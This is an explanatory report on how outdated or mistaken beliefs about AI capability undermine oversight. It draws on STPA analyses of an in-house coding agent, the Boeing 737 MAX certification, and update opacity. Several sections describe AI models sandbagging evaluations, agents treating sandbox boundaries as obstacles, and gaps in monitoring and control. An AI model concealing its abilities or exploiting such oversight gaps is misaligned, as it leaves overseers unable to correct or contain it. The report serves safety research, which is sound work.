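# Outdated beliefs about what an AI system can do, and how they cause oversight to fail

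## What overseers believe about an AI system, and three ways the belief goes wrong

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. The people and programs that do this choose safeguards based on what they believe the system can do. That belief may be wrong because it describes an earlier version of the system, or because it rests on a test that didn't bring out the system's full ability. In either case, the safeguards don't fit the system in use, and oversight can fail even when everyone follows the rules.

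Suppose an AI developer's engineers use a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little human direction. The safety team requires a person to review each change before it enters the company's codebase, makes the agent get permission for commands outside an approved list, and has a monitoring program score each session for risk after it ends. Then the company swaps in a stronger model. The agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the alert thresholds and review rules stay the same. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, call this a "model swap discontinuity". They built the scenario from public documents, without operational data, so it shows how the mismatch could arise but not how often it does.

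Parts of the scenario are routine, though. Microsoft offers customers of its cloud service an upgrade policy that automatically moves them to a new default model within two weeks of the change in default. Customers may also be unsure which model they are using. GitLab's *Docs* (2026), an entry in the software company's issue tracker, describes a customer whose automated code reviews kept failing on large changes. The reviews ran on a default model the customer had never selected, and several GitLab employees needed about a week to diagnose the problem.

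### Overseers and their assumptions

An overseer is a person, organisation or program that watches an AI system and can limit, correct or stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) count only people as overseers and divide their work into monitoring and intervening. They point out that intervening takes enough understanding to recognise when action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. They also place overseers at different distances from the system. A radiologist corrects a single AI-written report, a developer watches for drift over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. These people may hold different beliefs about the same system. For example, the developer may know of an update the radiologist has never heard of.

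Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person whose approval the system needs to a gate, and a person who can override an otherwise independent system to a switch. Neither position guarantees effective oversight, since the person also needs the relevant capacities, information and authority. Baum and Laux also describe someone who sets limits in advance, such as a person who adjusts the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake because it acts too fast for anyone to correct. Such limits, including the coding team's list of approved commands, depend heavily on what the person who set them believed at the time, because nobody examines the individual action.

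Explaining how programs can act as overseers requires a few terms. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, in response to an input. An AI system combines one or more models with other components. These include scaffolding, which is the tools, prompts and surrounding software that let a model act and work through long tasks. For example, a model with a calculator can solve problems it would get wrong alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets testers compare systems.

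Some automated overseers approve or block actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company's coding agent no longer asks the user for permission in this mode. Instead, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call. OpenAI uses a separate model call to decide whether its coding agent may cross a boundary, such as the edge of its sandbox (the restricted environment in which it runs). The company's reason is that training pushes the main agent towards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat the boundary as an obstacle.

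Other automated overseers grade finished work. One kind is the judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 study of how test conditions affect measured safety, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to grade whether models had rightly answered or refused 500 prompts, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to check a sample of about 3,500 responses.

A capability belief is an overseer's belief about what an AI system can do, whether written down or only implied by the safeguards. A team that lets an agent run approved commands unsupervised is assuming that the agent cannot do serious harm with them, even if nobody has said so. For an automated overseer, the term refers to the assumptions its developers built into its thresholds, instructions and training examples. Safety engineers include such beliefs in a controller's "process model", and *STAMP/STPA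 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists an outdated process model among the causes of failed AI oversight.

Two further quantities describe how much an error matters. Write *C* for what the system can really do and *B* for what the overseer believes it can do. The capability gap is *C* − *B*. The safety margin, *M*, is the amount of capability beyond *B* that the safeguards could still handle. The safeguards become inadequate when

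*C* − *B* > *M*.

Suppose a team believes its agent can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and its review process can handle tasks of up to three hours. The margin is two hours. If the new model can complete eight-hour tasks, the gap between the team's belief and the model's capability is seven hours, and the review process falls five hours short. Real capability can't be reduced to one number like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities by task, level of competence and the conditions in which the system works, so an overseer can have a large gap on one task and none on another.

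A control failure occurs when overseers cannot limit, correct or stop a system in time to prevent serious harm. This is close to what Carlucci and colleagues mean by loss of control inside a company. It is much less extreme than the scenario in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where AI systems escape everyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An excessive gap makes a control failure possible, but whether one happens also depends on what the system does with its ability.

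### Capability and propensity

That second factor is propensity, which is what a system tends to do, as distinct from capability, which is what it can do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction mathematically and gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation and still produce poor ones because it favours one gender or age group.

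More capability never hurts in their model. The chance of success at a task rises with ability θ and falls with difficulty *b*:

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

and *a* sets how steeply the curve climbs. For a propensity, θ stands for the strength of the tendency, and both too little and too much can spoil the result. Success is then likely only within a band from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ:

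P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)),

where *A* scales the peak to 1. One of their test questions offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless system would take the long shot and an overcautious one the certain $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. If the upper limit *b*ᵤ goes to infinity, the formula turns back into the capability curve. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

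A safeguard can rest on an assumption about an AI system's capabilities or about its propensities. A team may leave a sandbox lightly guarded because it thinks the agent cannot get out, or because it thinks the agent would not try. A new model can make either assumption false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should examine propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

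Overseers can also be wrong about what a system has just done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand. The hand was sometimes only in front of a ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Such a mistake can easily affect what overseers believe the system can do, since anyone who thinks the hand grasped the ball will conclude that it can grasp.

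### Three sources of error

An update to an AI system can make an overseer's accurate belief about it false. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its answer. After an update, a second patient with the same relevant details gets a different diagnosis, and the doctor cannot tell why. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how a user's mental model (their working picture of how a system behaves and where it fails) can continue to reflect an earlier state of the system. Retraining, a redesigned interface, or a change in the software the system depends on can cause this.

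People do relearn after an update. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint accuracy of people and their AI advisers dropped sharply after one and then recovered. But the advisers in such experiments make one recommendation at a time. Someone supervising a coding agent through long tasks gets feedback more slowly and finds it harder to interpret, so the same recovery may not occur.

Overseers can cause the change themselves, because giving an agent new tools alters the system even if the model stays the same. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which uses robots as its case study, warns that a planning program may also call on a new version under outdated assumptions, and that the new version may act in ways that existing policies barely cover. Even careful readers of the research literature can start with outdated beliefs, because academics generally test models that trail the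 best ones available, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) found in an audit of about 12,000 papers.

Weak testing makes an overseer's belief wrong from the day of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers observe only performance. If a model solves a problem it has not seen before, it can evidently solve problems of that kind. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, but the failure does not prove this, because the testers may have given it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little computing time. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better tools, prompts, training or computing budget. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*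 (2025) states that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Sandbagging also makes a belief wrong from the start, but here the cause is the model's behaviour. A sandbagging model conceals its true capability during a test, for example by giving wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that this is difficult to detect because sandbagging is a shortfall relative to the model's real capability, which the testers may not know. The experimenters therefore gave models harmless data-analysis questions and presented them as part of a test for dangerous capabilities. They then trained the models on documents that supported this false description, to see whether performance would fall once a model treated the description as true. If it did, a propensity, the tendency to hold back, would have corrupted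 the evidence about capability.

Strictly speaking, a belief is stale only if it was accurate when the overseer formed it and an update to the system has since made it wrong. A belief that comes from weak elicitation or sandbagging was never accurate, but it persists in the same way. Someone writes the test result into a safety document, managers grant permissions based on the document, and the permissions stay in force until somebody has a reason to reopen the question. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Rerunning the old test may well reveal that an update has changed the system, but it will probably repeat the error of a weak test, and a model that sandbagged the first time may do so again.

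### Underestimating and overestimating

The capability gap can be positive or negative. It is positive when the overseer underestimates the system, and the safeguards may then be too weak. In the case of the coding agent, the new model might do harm through commands that the team considered safe, or finish before the monitoring program reports. Carlucci and colleagues list this mismatch between safeguards and actual capability as a separate hazard. They require the company to detect it and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.

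An overseer who overestimates the system has a negative gap and usually relies on the system when they shouldn't. People hand over work that the system does badly, or stop checking its answers, and errors pass through. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes this worse. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act addresses errors in both directions. It calls for providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers properly understand the systems' "capacities and limitations" and stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on them.

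Two of the three sources of error, weak elicitation and sandbagging, lead overseers to underestimate a system. An update can lead them to underestimate or overestimate it, because retraining sometimes lowers accuracy, as Hatherley notes. Overseers can also overestimate a model if benchmark questions were in its training data, because its score will overstate how well it can answer new ones.

An overseer can make both mistakes about the same system. Reviewers of a coding agent usually read its explanation before or alongside its code, and Carlucci and colleagues expect them to confirm the stated intent rather than judge the code independently. Those reviewers may overestimate how reliably the agent writes correct code while underestimating what it could do outside its assigned task. Experience with the agent does not necessarily correct these mistakes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's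 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes an argument by Google DeepMind that relies on human oversight of AI systems inside the company. It objects, among other things, that operators may lack an accurate picture of what an agent can access or do, and that they scrutinise the agent less as they come to trust it. A long run of good work on ordinary tasks would strengthen that trust but reveal little about abilities those tasks don't require.

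## How a wrong belief becomes a failure of control

Several analyses of AI oversight now use STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. People, organisations and programs have to keep a system within safe limits, and they can fail to do so even when every part works. Older methods look for a part that broke and follow the chain of events from there.

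The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The people who planned the test had underestimated what the software could do, and their safeguard, the dummy, depended on the software firing the missile the pilot chose.

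### The control loop

Leveson and Thomas teach a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for finding such hazards in advance. It describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about the results. The controller has a process model (its beliefs about the process and its surroundings) and a control algorithm (its rule for choosing an action given those beliefs). A person's process model is their mental model, and their control algorithm is the procedures or habits they use to make decisions. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024, *From Silos to Systems*), so the scheme covers every kind of overseer.

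When a safety team supervises a coding agent, the team is the controller and the agent is the controlled process. Granting a permission, rejecting a change and ending a session are control actions. Logs, alerts and test results are feedback. The belief about what the agent can do is part of the team's process model. The handbook tells analysts to examine beliefs about capabilities, as well as beliefs about current states, past actions and likely future behaviour.

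One of the handbook's worked examples is an aircraft's automatic brake controller. If the wheels skid after touchdown, the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, and the wheel-speed signal may briefly read zero although the aircraft is still moving. The controller's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped, so the controller issues no brake command and the aircraft may not slow down enough. Not braking would be reasonable if the aircraft had stopped, and is unsafe here only because the process model is wrong.

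An outdated belief about an AI system can lead to harm through the same steps:

1. The system comes to differ from the overseer's process model, for example because the company installs a stronger model or gives the old one new tools.
2. Feedback fails to correct the process model. It may be wrong, it may arrive late or never, the overseer may misread or ignore it, or the design may provide no such feedback at all.
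3. The overseer applies its usual rule to the old belief. A team keeps a command on the approved list because it thinks the agent can do little harm with it.
4. The resulting action, or failure to act, is unsafe given what the system can really do.
5. If conditions are unfavourable, harm follows.

STPA has four categories of unsafe action. A controller may fail to act when it needs to, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. An outdated belief can cause any of them. A safety team might leave a dangerous permission in place, grant a new one, end a session only after the damage is done, or lift extra monitoring after a week because a week was enough for the previous model.

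Under the handbook's method, analysts describe an unsafe action by the real conditions that make it unsafe, then look for its causes. They would write "the team leaves the command approved when the agent can do serious harm with it" and leave out the team's beliefs. This separation is useful because a wrong process model is only one possible cause. A controller can also break down, follow a bad rule, or obey an unsafe instruction from another controller. Sometimes the controller gives the right command, but the command never reaches the process or has no effect.

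Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: an early-warning system for sepsis in premature infants, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main concepts and steps carried over, although the researchers had to adapt them to features of AI such as opaque models and uncertain capabilities. Uncertainty about capabilities makes step 2 much harder. Brake engineers can list what the controller needs to know and fit a sensor for each item, but no sensor can measure what a language model can do. Overseers have to infer it from tests and from what the model does in use.

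### A coding agent inside an AI company

In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a scenario with a coding agent inside an AI company. Their model has three controllers: the safety and security team, the company's software engineers, and the agent itself, which acts on the company's code. They identify eight hazards and concentrate on H-4, a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its actual capability or autonomy. If the mismatch has already caused losses, they recommend that the company halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and restart it only after checking the safeguards against the capability it has shown.

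To find how such hazards arise, the researchers had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, verified them, and used a second instance to group them into roughly 30 types. In the type they call "stale or cached feedback", information was accurate when the controller received it, but the system has since changed. In another, a controller withdraws a permission, but the agent keeps it through a credential issued earlier. The controller then wrongly believes the permission is gone, because its command did not take full effect. Some types involve no false belief. For example, the safety team may see that it needs to stop the agent, but its decision procedure takes so long that the order comes too late.

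They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which is designed to find problems that can arise while everyone does their job normally. With it, they found two patterns that lead to H-4. One is the sudden "model swap discontinuity" described earlier, which they think could happen if a company releases a model internally before it has finished testing the model or updated the monitors.

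The other pattern, "correlated control drift", develops over weeks and months. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, and staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the agent produces more and more code for the same reviewers. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken control in response to the same pressures, such as productivity targets and too many false alarms. Layered safeguards help because one can catch what another misses, but if all of them loosen together, the same problem can pass through every layer. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson had already included a step in STPA in which analysts consider how controls degrade over time.

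Slow feedback makes both patterns worse. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's description of a 30-minute delay in reviewing its internal coding sessions, and Anthropic's figure of roughly thirty session summaries that people review each week. Because monitoring happens after a session ends, the risk score may arrive when the code is already in use. The companies' published documents also leave responsibility unclear. They describe access controls and sandboxes in some detail, but not who keeps the underlying policies up to date. They name someone who can expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that the companies may have assigned these roles without publishing them.

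The analysis is based on public documents, and the researchers did not confirm that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because that would require incident records that only the companies have. Their account of drift assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

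### How the gap outgrows the safety margin

A simple model shows how these errors combine over time. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *t* be the number of months since the last assessment of the system. Then

gap(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *e* + *h*,

where *g*(*t*) is the growth in capability since that assessment, *e* is the elicitation gap it left, and *h* is any further ability that the model concealed. The system outruns its safeguards when gap(*t*) is greater than the safety margin *M*.

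Suppose capability grows by 1 point a month, the elicitation gap is 4 points, the model conceals nothing, and the margin is 8 points. The gap is then *t* + 4, which passes 8 after the fourth month. If the team reviews the system every six months, the safeguards are inadequate for the last two months of each cycle. More generally, if capability grows at a steady rate *r* and reviews come every *T* months, the uncovered time in each cycle is

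*T* − (*M* − *e* − *h*)/*r*.

The safeguards are adequate for the whole cycle if the result is negative, and inadequate for the whole cycle if *e* + *h* is already as large as the margin.

| Change to the example | Months uncovered in each cycle |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 6 |
| Capability grows by 2 points a month | 4 of 6 |
| Better testing cuts the elicitation gap to 2 | 0 of 6 |
| The model conceals 4 points of ability | 6 of 6 |
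| The team reviews the system every 4 months | 0 of 4 |
| The margin shrinks by half a point a month | 3.3 of 6 |

More frequent reviews solve the problem in the original example, but they would not help if the model concealed 4 points. The gap would then equal the margin on the day of the review, and repeating the same test would not reduce it. Unless the test itself improves, a review removes only the part of the gap that comes from growth. The team also has to act on the result. If the team records 6 points of growth but leaves the safeguards unchanged, its belief becomes more accurate, but the margin falls from 8 to 2, which is less than the elicitation gap.

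The last row shows correlated drift. Capability grows as before, but the safeguards weaken at the same time, so the two meet after about 2.7 months instead of four.

Adding the terms is a simplification, partly because it puts capability on a single scale. The terms can also overlap. Suppose a model can break into a server only with a tool the testers left out, and would have failed the task deliberately even with the tool. A team that measured the effects of the missing tool and the deliberate failure separately, then added them, would count the same hidden ability twice. The terms may also enlarge each other. The elicitation gap may widen as capability grows, because a stronger model can make better use of missing tools. Finally, capability may grow in jumps. If a new model added 5 points at once in the first month, the gap would be at least 9 and the safeguards would already be inadequate.

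### The Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX describe how a piece of flight-control software became more powerful while many of the people responsible for checking it kept their earlier beliefs about it. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes the software, called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and on both flights the sensor data were wrong.

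The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing originally designed MCAS to activate only at higher speeds, in conditions commercial flights do not normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The committee took both figures from Boeing's design documents.

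The new limit was more than four times the original, and anyone who still believed the original was underestimating the limit by 1.9 degrees. MCAS also now worked in a wider range of flight conditions and could activate repeatedly, which it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

Boeing's leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. On the same day, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated far outside the normal range of flight. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed to the request. The committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

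Other FAA staff, who were involved in flight tests, did know about the change, according to Courthouse News' account of a certification timeline compiled by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). Certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the modifications. Boeing disputes that it hid anything. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded design many times, and that FAA personnel had observed it in certification flights.

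These accounts are compatible, because the FAA as an organisation had the information but it did not reach everyone who needed it. The committee quotes a finding to this effect from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. The panel found that details about MCAS had gone in fragments to disconnected groups, which made the implications hard to recognise. It also found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe MCAS's expansion to lower speeds.

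While these beliefs were in place, the FAA made Boeing responsible again for approving two safety analyses that covered MCAS. The FAA had kept those approvals for itself until it handed them back between December 2016 and January 2017. Certification produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS. The beliefs were still in place when the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

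Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The Lion Air accident report, which the House committee quotes, concluded that a crew that did not know about MCAS might mistake its activation for the speed trim system, an older function that moves the stabiliser more slowly. Boeing's bulletin to airlines after the crash did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November 2018, twelve days after the crash.

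Boeing's engineers chose the new limit and wrote it down, so the problem was getting the correct figure to the right people. But when a developer trains a stronger language model, there may be no document that lists its new abilities, because nobody has found them yet.

### Testing whether the belief was the cause

An overseer's false belief about what an AI system can do is a cause of an accident only if a correct belief would have led the overseer to act differently. That different action must also have been early enough and effective enough to prevent the harm. The test changes only the belief and keeps the rules, deadlines, incentives and lines of authority as they were. If the overseer would have acted the same way knowing the system's real capability, the false belief did not cause the accident.

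Only some delays involve a false belief. If a warning about a coding agent sits unread in a queue, the safety team does not yet know about the problem, and faster feedback might change its decision. If the team has read the warning and is waiting for a manager to approve a shutdown, its belief is already correct. Carlucci and colleagues list the two cases as separate scenarios.

They also describe controllers who know the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it. An engineer may know that an agent has too many permissions but leave them in place because removing them would delay a project. An analyst may realise that a new model is too capable for its safeguards but lack the authority to restrict it. The test should then apply to whoever has that authority, because that person may still hold the outdated belief.

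The FAA official would probably have refused to remove MCAS from the manual if they had known how it had been redesigned. The case for removing it was that it operated far outside normal flight, and the redesign had undermined that. It is less certain that a refusal would have saved the Lion Air flight, since the pilots would still have had to recognise the fault and respond in time. A refusal could not have been enough to prevent the second crash if that crew's airline had passed on the description of MCAS that Boeing released four months before the crash, because the pilots would already have had the information.

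The evidence is stronger for the certification review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that if FAA technical staff had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, the agency would likely have required an issue paper. That paper would likely have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose. This is expert opinion about a hypothetical, but it describes what the FAA would have done differently and how that could have exposed the problem.

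Boeing's own conduct is harder to explain by a false belief, because the company had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to MCAS. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeatedly noted this finding in internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* summarises the committee's conclusion that Boeing changed neither the design nor pilot training to deal with slow responses. According to the same article, the FAA seems to have become concerned about slow responses within weeks of the first crash and still did not act.

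Some people at Boeing were wrong about other things, however. In June 2016 an employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down in either crash. The test therefore has to be applied to each decision separately, because a company can know about one danger and be mistaken about another.

If the committee's reading is right, commercial pressure also helped to create the FAA's false belief about MCAS, and that belief led to a lighter review. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system. Boeing says that it still identified MCAS by name to the FAA and called it new.

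The design was dangerous regardless of what anyone believed about it. The FAA's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. Better knowledge at the FAA could have prevented the crashes only if it had led someone to fix such faults, ground the aircraft or prepare pilots to deal with them. A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

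The test can mislead when either of two causes would have produced the failure on its own. Suppose a safety team doesn't know that its coding agent has become more capable, and its managers would have refused to restrict the agent even if the team had known. Correcting only the belief would not have prevented the failure, and neither would replacing only the managers, so each cause seems irrelevant when examined separately. An investigator also has to check whether changing both would have prevented it.

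Companies can also use the test before anything goes wrong. They can ask the people who supervise an agent what they would do if they learned that it could complete eight-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks. If nobody would change a permission or a review rule, or nobody has the authority to, more accurate tests of the agent's abilities will not make it safer.

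## System updates, and evidence that arrives late

A product name such as ChatGPT refers to a model together with its tools, limits and connected services. The provider or the customer can change any of these without changing the name. A team may therefore approve one system and later supervise a different one, while relying on a belief that was correct when the first was tested. How wrong the belief becomes depends on how much more the system can do since the test and how soon the team finds out.

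### What can change under the same name

Six kinds of change can affect what a system can do. The last column of the table is a judgement based on who makes each change and who has a reason to announce it.

| What changes | Example | Would an overseer hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The provider replaces the default model | Often, but the notice may go to whoever manages the account |
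| Scaffolding | New instructions let an agent split a long task into parts | Rarely, if the provider runs the scaffolding |
| Tools | An engineer connects the agent to a database | Only if company rules make the engineer report it |
| Computing budget | The provider lets the model reason for longer before answering | Seldom; answers may just become slower or cost more |
| Permissions | A manager grants an exception to a review rule | Only if someone keeps a record of exceptions |
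| Connected software | Another company updates a service the agent can reach | Probably not; that company may not know the agent exists |

Developers usually give more notice of new weights than of other updates, but customers can still lose track of which version they are using because one name often covers several. Researchers have the same problem with published studies, many of which report only that they tested "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. The audit *Frontier Lag* had to assume a version for these studies.

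Two papers from 2023 documented how updates can change an AI system's performance. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Critics replied that this change in behaviour did not necessarily mean a loss of capability. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding. It estimated that most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but they still make the same kinds of change.

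A spending cap can limit an AI agent less over time even if the dollar amount stays the same. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Suppose a safety team caps an agent at $100 per task and lets the provider move it to newer, cheaper models. If the trend holds for that kind of work, a year from now $100 will buy what would cost about $1,300 today.

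Changes in connected software can change what a model can do, even when the model itself stays the same. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had it attack the Firefox browser. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It could use the information in each patch against browsers that still lacked the fix. An overseer who watched only for changes to the model would have missed this change in what it could do.

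### Update opacity

A team may know that a system was updated and still not understand what the update changed. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. It occurs when expert users examine a system and still cannot say why the current version gives output *y* for an input *x* when the previous version gave *z*. Most discussions of opaque AI concern a single version whose reasoning nobody can follow. Explaining the current version's output does not remove update opacity, because users also need to know why the previous version's output was different.

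The effects of an update are hard to predict because small changes in training can have large consequences. Even the order of training examples can alter the finished model. Since retraining can also lower accuracy, the doctor in Hatherley's example cannot assume that the newer diagnosis is better.

Two copies of a system can also come to behave differently. Hatherley imagines a doctor who works at two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system. Each hospital updates its copy with local data, and the copies give different diagnoses for patients who are alike in all relevant respects. General-purpose models can vary similarly when customers give them different tools and instructions. Experience with an agent at one company may therefore mislead someone who supervises it at another.

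Under what Hatherley calls conventional updating, the provider occasionally retrains the model to fix a particular problem, and can announce each new version. Under continuous updating, new data flow back into the model all the time, so the provider has no clear moment to issue a warning and an overseer has no obvious date on which to rerun a test.

Banning updates would not solve the problem, since a system's performance can get worse even when the system doesn't change. Hatherley gives the example of a celebrity being diagnosed with a rare disease. News coverage leads many more people to see their doctors, and a model trained on earlier patients may now perform badly. An overseer who still believes the original accuracy figure would then overestimate the system.

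In 2026 Ferrario and Hatherley extended the idea from model updates to updates of the whole system. Their version includes changes to data processing, decision thresholds, interfaces and oversight procedures that affect the outputs or what the outputs mean to a user. For example, if a hospital lowers the score at which a system marks a patient as high-risk, the same patient may get a different label even though the model hasn't changed.

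A user may not know what has changed in an AI system even when the organisation documents its updates. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant information, or the record is buried in technical documents or held by another department. Sometimes the user has the record but finds it too technical or has no time to read it, as with a clinician treating an emergency or an engineer who has forty changes from a coding agent to review before the end of the day.

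Ferrario and Hatherley think that telling everyone about every change would make things worse, because the important notices would get lost among the trivial ones. They also think the EU's AI Act doesn't settle which changes users should hear about. Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Many changes that fall short of this still affect how far a user should rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a lower threshold at which the provider would have to tell the people affected.

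Their work mainly concerns systems whose outputs users see and act on. New capabilities can be harder to notice. A doctor who gets a different diagnosis from an updated system at least has a sign that something has changed. But a coding agent that has become able to break out of its sandbox may keep writing the same kind of code, so its overseers would see no difference until it used the new ability or someone tested for it.

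### How fast beliefs age

Missing an update does more harm when AI systems are improving quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a test of reasoning across many academic disciplines, and the best model tried scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Some of the rise may come from tools, which Fable 5.2 had and the early 2025 models did not. Even so, an overseer who still relied on the 2025 result would badly underestimate the system people now use.

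METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, the same increase as from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in the earlier example of a team and its agent.

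The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR estimates how long each task takes from a limited number of human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were one hour, its true horizon could then be anywhere from 26 minutes to 2.3 hours. At METR's original growth rate, horizons would increase by that same factor in about five months.

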